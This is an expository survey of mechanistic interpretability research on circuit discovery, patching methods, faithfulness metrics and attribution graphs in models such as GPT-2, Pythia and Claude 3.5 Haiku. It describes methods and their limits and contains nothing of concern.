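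Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was imperfect, and ablation usually still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits. An ablation score therefore reflects both what a head contributed and how well the rest of the model compensated for its loss.

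### Patching a direction the model may not use

A head or an MLP layer can carry many kinds of information, so researchers also patch single directions within an activation. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the amounts of v in the activations from prompts A and B. Patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction v for which this patch changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find a direction the model does not normally use.

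Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third transmits x. Patching along the sum of the first two units, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as if this direction stored the input, because variation in the disconnected first unit has made the dormant second unit nonzero.

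Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They looked for a direction carrying the position signal and patched it between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. This reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but patching the layer's entire activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. At least 2,304 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. When they removed the part of their direction that lay in these dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. They also found a stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

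A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, which reversed the model's preference on average. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the name movers' queries cannot read, patching still reduced the logit difference by 127.5 per cent. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and confirming any result with evidence other than the change in output.

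In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that good explanations can also fail the test of removing ignored dimensions. In the copying network, the third unit does transmit x. But part of its direction lies in dimensions that the output ignores, and when they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8.

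This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as in the experiments on GPT-2, the patch gives 5 again. Rescaling has the same effect when patching along the supposedly illusory direction, so the rescaled test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles.

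Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component need not change the answer alone, since three components with an effect of this size would together change it. That argument supports treating the effect as large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that the layer normally contributes it. The whole-layer patch is better evidence on that question, because replacing the layer's complete activation with one from a sentence with the opposite name order did not push the model towards the other name.

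*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same comparison between learned directions and whole activations. It shows that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway even when the change is no larger than the natural difference between two prompts, so the size of an edit is not a reliable warning sign. It also notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted had a larger effect than the 123.6 per cent from patching the whole residual stream. A learned direction can therefore exaggerate an effect even where the model does use the information.

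### One task, several mechanisms

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over 15 templates and both orders of the names. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found circuits of features that largely agreed with Wang and colleagues' circuit but differed subtly between the two name orders. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argued that tests often do not fully investigate how a circuit's components behave when the prompts change.

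Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They started from the heads that directly affect the answer and looked for what made each one attend where it did. To do this, they split the head's QK matrix into separate directions and found a small set of signals whose removal would bring the attention below a threshold. Each signal is one earlier component's output along one direction. They then repeated the process for the heads that produced those signals.

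They built 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of template and name order, and grouped the resulting circuits by how many signals they shared. The grouping depended on the model:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families, one for each order of the names.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller families, which followed the wording of the templates.
- In Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, they tended to separate by name order, but several groups cut across both order and wording.

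GPT-2's two families use many of the same heads. One of the main name movers appears in both, but the signals that shape its queries point in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and this mark makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this signal cannot identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. Franco and colleagues consider the language model's descriptions suggestive, and the grouping into families does not depend on them.

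The level of detail also affects how many circuits there seem to be. The families became clearer when Franco and colleagues compared connections instead of components, and clearer still when they compared signals. Two prompts can therefore use the same heads while those heads respond to different information in each. However, the method does not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

Wang and colleagues' circuit is still good evidence about which heads matter across their set of sentences. But it averages over at least two ways of finding the right name, so it may not describe how GPT-2 handles any particular sentence. Anyone who claims to have found "the" circuit for a task has to specify the model, the family of prompts and the level of detail. Whether another search method would find the same circuit is a separate question. For Gemma-2 2B, nobody has yet identified which properties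 of a prompt determine its family.

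## Automatic circuit discovery and whether the circuit found is unique

Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 by hand, deciding after each patching experiment where to look next. Several algorithms now do this search automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into choosing a behaviour to measure, choosing the units to study, and patching until only the necessary connections remain, and it automates the patching. The algorithm produces a list of connections, and people still have to work out what each component does.

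### Testing one connection at a time

These methods treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Each edge carries one component's output to an input of a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Each of its 144 heads has separate inputs for queries, keys and values, and each input receives one edge from the embedding and one from every component in earlier layers, for a total of 31,320 edges. Another 1,014 edges lead into the MLP layers, and 157 lead to the output.

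Conmy and colleagues' algorithm is called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC):

1. Run the model on corrupted prompts and save all the activations. Choose a threshold τ.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Replace the activation on that edge with its corrupted value. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
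4. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than τ, leave it out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered every type of component in the known circuit.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect which circuit it finds. If either of two edges is enough for the right answer, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the opposite order would give a different circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that the order mattered in one of their experiments. ACDC also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers.

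### Estimating the effect from gradients

ACDC needs a separate forward pass (a run of the model) for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating all the effects at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), has three steps:

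1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, saving the activations.
2. Run one backward pass on the clean prompt, which computes the gradient of the loss at every component's input.
3. Score each edge as (z′ − z) · g and keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Here z is the sending component's clean output, z′ is its corrupted output, and g is the gradient at the receiving component's input. The score is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the edge carried z′ instead of z.

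The estimate fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose a metric rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixes this with EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several inputs that blend the corrupted prompt's embeddings with the clean prompt's. With five steps, the activation in the example takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying the average slope of 0.4 by the change of −2 gives −0.8, which is close to the true effect of −1. The averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence as the metric. KL divergence doesn't work with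 plain EAP because it is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero.

For one batch of prompts on GPT-2 small, ACDC takes about 32,500 forward passes. EAP takes three passes in total, and EAP-IG with five steps takes about 15.

EAP's estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues found that, in a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects of patching each edge. Even so, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better overall than ACDC did across three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had selected worked better than EAP alone.

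### How researchers score the methods

Testing automatic methods against hand-made circuits assumes that those circuits are right. Conmy and colleagues' version of the name-completion circuit has 1,041 edges, and they expect circuits like it to include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. If an automatic method finds a different circuit, that circuit might be more accurate than the hand-made one.

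Hanna and colleagues therefore scored circuits by faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though circuits based on true patching effects were sometimes more faithful than either. Some circuits were unfaithful even though they shared many components with a reference circuit.

Another solution is to plant a known algorithm. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know which edges the program uses. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two such models, one that reverses a list and one that calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold. With activations from corrupted inputs, which the researchers generally prefer, it did poorly, scoring 0.20 on the list-reversing model, where 1 means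 perfect recovery. Tests on planted algorithms therefore don't establish which way of patching will find the right circuit in a model that learned from data.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 tests discovery methods on a common set of tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs has the best average performance on it. In the paper's own experiments, on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC did better. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered 2 to 15 per cent. EAP-IG scores each edge independently, so the top edges may not join up into a working path. Hanna and colleagues had used a greedy search to select edges, because it gave more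 faithful circuits than taking the highest scores. ACDC required a lot of compute, as the full extraction process took about 736 GPU-hours.

### How the test changes the verdict

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, single edges or whole paths
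- what value to put in place of an activation
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of methods. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

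The way researchers patch activations changes what a circuit must do to pass a faithfulness test. If they insert clean activations into the circuit during a corrupted run, the clean signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit. If they instead corrupt every edge outside the circuit during a clean run, the clean signal can only travel through the circuit, which makes the test stricter. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices of this kind, and concluded that the scores partly reflect the researchers' method.

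In Pythia models, a circuit's measured accuracy can depend greatly on what replaces the activations outside it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used corrupted activations, the average accuracy of their ACDC circuits ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, depending on the model. With average activations, the range was 0.14 to 0.68, and with zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. ACDC had selected these circuits using corrupted activations, so their scores on that test are probably inflated.

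Scoring components instead of edges also made circuits look better. The researchers took the edges that ACDC had selected under every test condition. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when only these edges carried clean activations. It rose to between 0.51 and 0.99 when every outgoing edge from the same components carried them, which restored many connections that ACDC had rejected. The gap was largest in Pythia-1.4b, at 85 percentage points.

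### Many explanations for one small network

Even if researchers agree on a test, several circuits might pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP rather than a transformer, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

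They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 valid labellings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to neurons. There are several ways to compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers chose two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that would respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate values should. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

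As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a candidate circuit can easily reproduce the network's behaviour. A varied set of prompts would rule out many more candidates. The counts also treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms passed the same intervention test. If a search procedure and a stored table could both pass the test for the same network, passing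 it would not show that the network contains a learned optimiser.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. For someone who wants a single explanation, choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. The researchers suggest stricter tests that require a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

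### Different circuits, same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different in a language model also work differently. In their copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. It must then produce the target. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they appear in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, producing 75 circuits across the five models.

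Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, it averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that these models have special mechanisms for rare words.

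To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for only one band. If these extra edges did something specific to that band, they should mainly improve accuracy there. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. Across the five models, 81 to 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

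Most of the variation seems to come from the search itself. Only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges in Pythia-1.4b appeared in all three runs for the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the words used in the other runs. In the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. These shared edges include the induction mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern were among the components common to every condition.

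A transfer test is convincing only if it can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task where one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "give the memorised answer". Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the transfer tests detected the difference. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, as in the copying task, the circuits looked different but transferred broadly. The tests could have missed small effects, and the researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

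This is good evidence that ACDC can return many versions of one mechanism. It is compatible with Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 uses different signals for the two name orders, because they changed the sentence structure and looked inside the heads. Two different algorithms might still describe the shared mechanism equally well, as happened with XOR.

### Circuits shared between tasks

A circuit might also be stable because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. The task's circuit was the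 set of components selected for at least half of those examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

They called a circuit consistent if most of each example's components belonged to the task's circuit, and specific if ablating it hurt its own task more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did.

| Measure, using EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
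|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost when the ablated circuit is the task's own | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. Name completion was an exception, where ablating the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. Early results with learned features in one model resembled those for neurons.

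The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, another fast scoring method. At the level of heads and MLP layers, the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Much of the sharing comes from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. Switching off an MLP layer is likely to damage almost any task, so these results are less informative about circuits made of attention heads, such as the one for name completion. The comparison also covers components rather than edges, and two tasks could use the same components but connect them differently.

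Even unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, share most of their components. Earlier work treated shared components as evidence that two tasks share an algorithm, but that inference requires showing that related tasks overlap more than unrelated ones do. Tests of necessity need a similar comparison, because a circuit whose ablation ruins a task may be specific to that task or needed for every task.

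### Looking for agreement across paraphrases

Corrupted prompts are one source of instability, because different corruptions can lead to different circuits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose a search that does not use them, called Spectral Circuit Analysis. It assumes that rewording a prompt changes superficial details but leaves the underlying computation the same:

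1. Write several paraphrases of each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for each one, and average over the paraphrases.
2. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for its MLP weights, use singular value decomposition to find the few gradient directions that account for 95 per cent of the variation across examples.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by multiplying two numbers. One measures how well the examples' gradients agree within that group, and the other measures how large a part the head or matrix has in the main directions.

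On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method performed about as well as or better than the EAP methods. For name completion in GPT-2 small, the ten heads it ranked highest all belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had found.

Averaging over paraphrases should make the result depend less on the wording of any one prompt. But the method ranks heads and MLP matrices without identifying the connections between them. Agreement among gradients also does not rule out another set of components that would work equally well. Although the search needs no corrupted prompts, Zhang and colleagues evaluate the ranking by replacing the selected components' activations with corrupted ones, so the score still depends on the choice of corruption.

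Even a search that returned the same circuit every time would describe only one trained model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed. The model had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Xu looked for heads whose outputs varied in many directions across prompts, checked whether they attended to the code word, and then ablated them. In one run, removing four heads reduced accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. All six models learned the task, but each used different heads.

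## Feature circuits in large language models

Most circuits traced through attention heads come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It still found the heads that mattered, but its explanation of what those heads compute was only partly right.

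### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

To answer a multiple-choice question with the letter A, B, C or D, a model has to identify the right answer and match it to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla does the matching. The 7-billion-parameter version seems able to identify some right answers without being able to match them to their letters. On a standard set of exam questions, it scored 26 per cent when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, and 32 per cent when the researchers instead checked which answer's text it assigned the highest probability. The larger model scored 68 per cent by letter and 65 per cent by text.

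The researchers first measured how much each head and MLP layer directly raised the logit of the right letter, compared with the average for the four letters. Across 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. They then patched in the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, which was enough to recover almost all of the model's performance on that other answer.

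Patching one component at a time showed that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers suspected that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but did not investigate this. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect because it carries information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where later heads use it in their queries.

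Those later heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without loss of performance, and found that the queries and keys seemed to encode "Nth item in a list". If the heads used only this information, they should still find the third option when its label is a random letter instead of C. In that test, it accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour, so the heads also use information that the researchers had not identified.

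### Superposition

Even a complete explanation of what an attention head does on one kind of prompt may not cover what it does on others, because a component can have several unrelated functions. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as possible. When only the first concept is present, a later layer that takes the dot product with each direction gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes the two errors. When the first two concepts are both present, the dot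 product for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as few concepts are present at once. But the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so a researcher who looks at that neuron alone will see a mixture of them.

### From MLP layers to an attribution graph

If concepts overlap in this way, researchers have to separate them before they can trace how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out a method for this, which they used on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result is an attribution graph, which shows how the tokens of one prompt and the features they activate influenced one another and the output. The method has seven steps:

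1. Train a transcoder to imitate the MLP layers. It reads the residual stream and reproduces the layers' outputs using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. This gives a replacement model.
3. Choose a prompt and run the original model on it. In the replacement model, freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation at their values from this run, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong.
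4. Compute the direct effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output.
5. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features by examining the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, and group those with similar roles.
7. Strengthen or suppress features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

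In the first step, let x^ℓ be the residual stream that feeds the MLP in layer ℓ. The transcoder's feature activations are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

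ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′ ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′)

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the true output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

The third step makes the connections between features linear. The transcoder has already taken over the non-linear part of the MLP layers, and freezing removes what remains in attention and normalisation. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is then

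A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge is 3. If two other features contribute 2 and −1, the "Austin" feature receives 4 in total, and becomes active if this is above its threshold.

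A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, the researchers take the absolute values of the weights on the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes and a more cautious one left 236.

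### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the state's capital.

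The attribution graph contains the second route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. The Texas features and the capital-name features both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by pushing their activations below zero:

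- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but largely left the features for naming a capital alone. The model answered with other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but not those for Texas.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to complete the sentence with words that were not capitals.

They also took features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in a place other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

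Swapping Texas for California gives the best evidence here that the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital. If the model relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, inserting California would probably not produce Sacramento. The circuit uses one retrieved fact to retrieve another, but a search among alternatives would require more. The same method found that features for candidate rhyming words were active before the model started a line of verse, which is closer to such a search.

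### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. These examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. Its largest version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded those the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for that transcoder and 21.7 per cent for the one trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding the errors back makes the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly on the chosen prompt, but each error appears in the graph as a node with no inputs and no interpretation. For one garbled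 request to write malware, nearly all the nodes at the words of the request were errors, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The two models could have identical activations and still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graphs and the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew significantly over further layers. The interventions on feature groups are a coarser test, because the researchers typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Some direct effects also follow automatically from how they intervened. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

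A graph from a cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent the model by hiding interactions between features, which could matter for finding an internal optimiser. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. Its graph was easier to read, but it hid the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, which the separate transcoders showed. If a model improved a candidate answer little by little over several layers, a cross-layer graph might hide that too.

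The graphs also show only features that were active. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress these. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the features for declining stayed inactive, but the default graph leaves them out. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

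Anthropic estimated that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits in a graph for a prompt of only tens of words. This is partly because the features are often more specific than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They therefore group features by hand, which probably loses information and makes it harder to compare prompts.

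### Where the model looks

Freezing the attention patterns is a bigger drawback. When an induction head completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is in a sense a step backwards from the analysis of two-layer models. They found many prompts for which the missing attention mechanism made the graph essentially useless.

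Kamath and colleagues addressed this in July 2025 by breaking attention scores into terms for pairs of features and adding these to the attribution graphs. The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 235 active features at each of two positions, one head's score could have about 55,000 terms. A model may also spread one attention mechanism over several heads, in which case no single head's terms would explain it.

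Looking for a few important directions in each head might reduce the number of terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces in the queries and keys of two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some encode a word's category, and others encode which items in a text go together. A researcher can then calculate how much each subspace contributes to a head's attention.

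### Calculations that look like look-up tables

Attribution graphs can also suggest a different kind of algorithm from the one researchers found by other methods. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through several parallel pathways. One handles the last digits and contains a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. Together, all the pathways single out 95.

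When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. This fits the account well, but suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts.

Features such as "6 and 9" are necessary because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature activates when the separate contributions from the two numbers add up to more than a threshold. Suppose this happens for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of these pairs must also exceed the threshold, although neither equals 5. The model therefore first needs an intermediate layer of features for particular combinations.

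In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a calculation that other researchers had already explained. It used GPT-2 small and the year-completion task from the ACDC tests, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found MLP neurons that together compare years, lowering the logits of years before the starting year and raising those of later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, made an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, and measured how the most influential features responded to other starting years.

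The features overlapped with the earlier account but were less tidy:

- The feature with the strongest link to "18" promotes large numbers, mainly those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It can support 62 after 90.
- Another is active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promotes years from about 10 to 30.
- A third responds only when the starting year is 11.
- A fourth promotes small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task.
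- A fifth promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "cons" in "pros and cons".

The neurons Hanna and colleagues found look like parts of a general comparison, while several of Goodfire's features look like entries in a lookup table. Some of the difference may come from the method. Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt, which would favour features specific to 1711, and measured each one in isolation. The transcoder may also split a general mechanism into narrow cases, because its training favours features that are rarely active. An attribution graph full of special cases is therefore weak evidence that the model has no general procedure. Someone looking for a learned optimiser could miss one for the same reason.

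### Training for smaller circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that a particular task didn't need. For simple tasks involving Python code, this left circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

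One task was to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark: the first signals that there is a quotation mark, and the second whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. This is close to a complete algorithm, and it includes the attention step that ordinary attribution graphs leave out.

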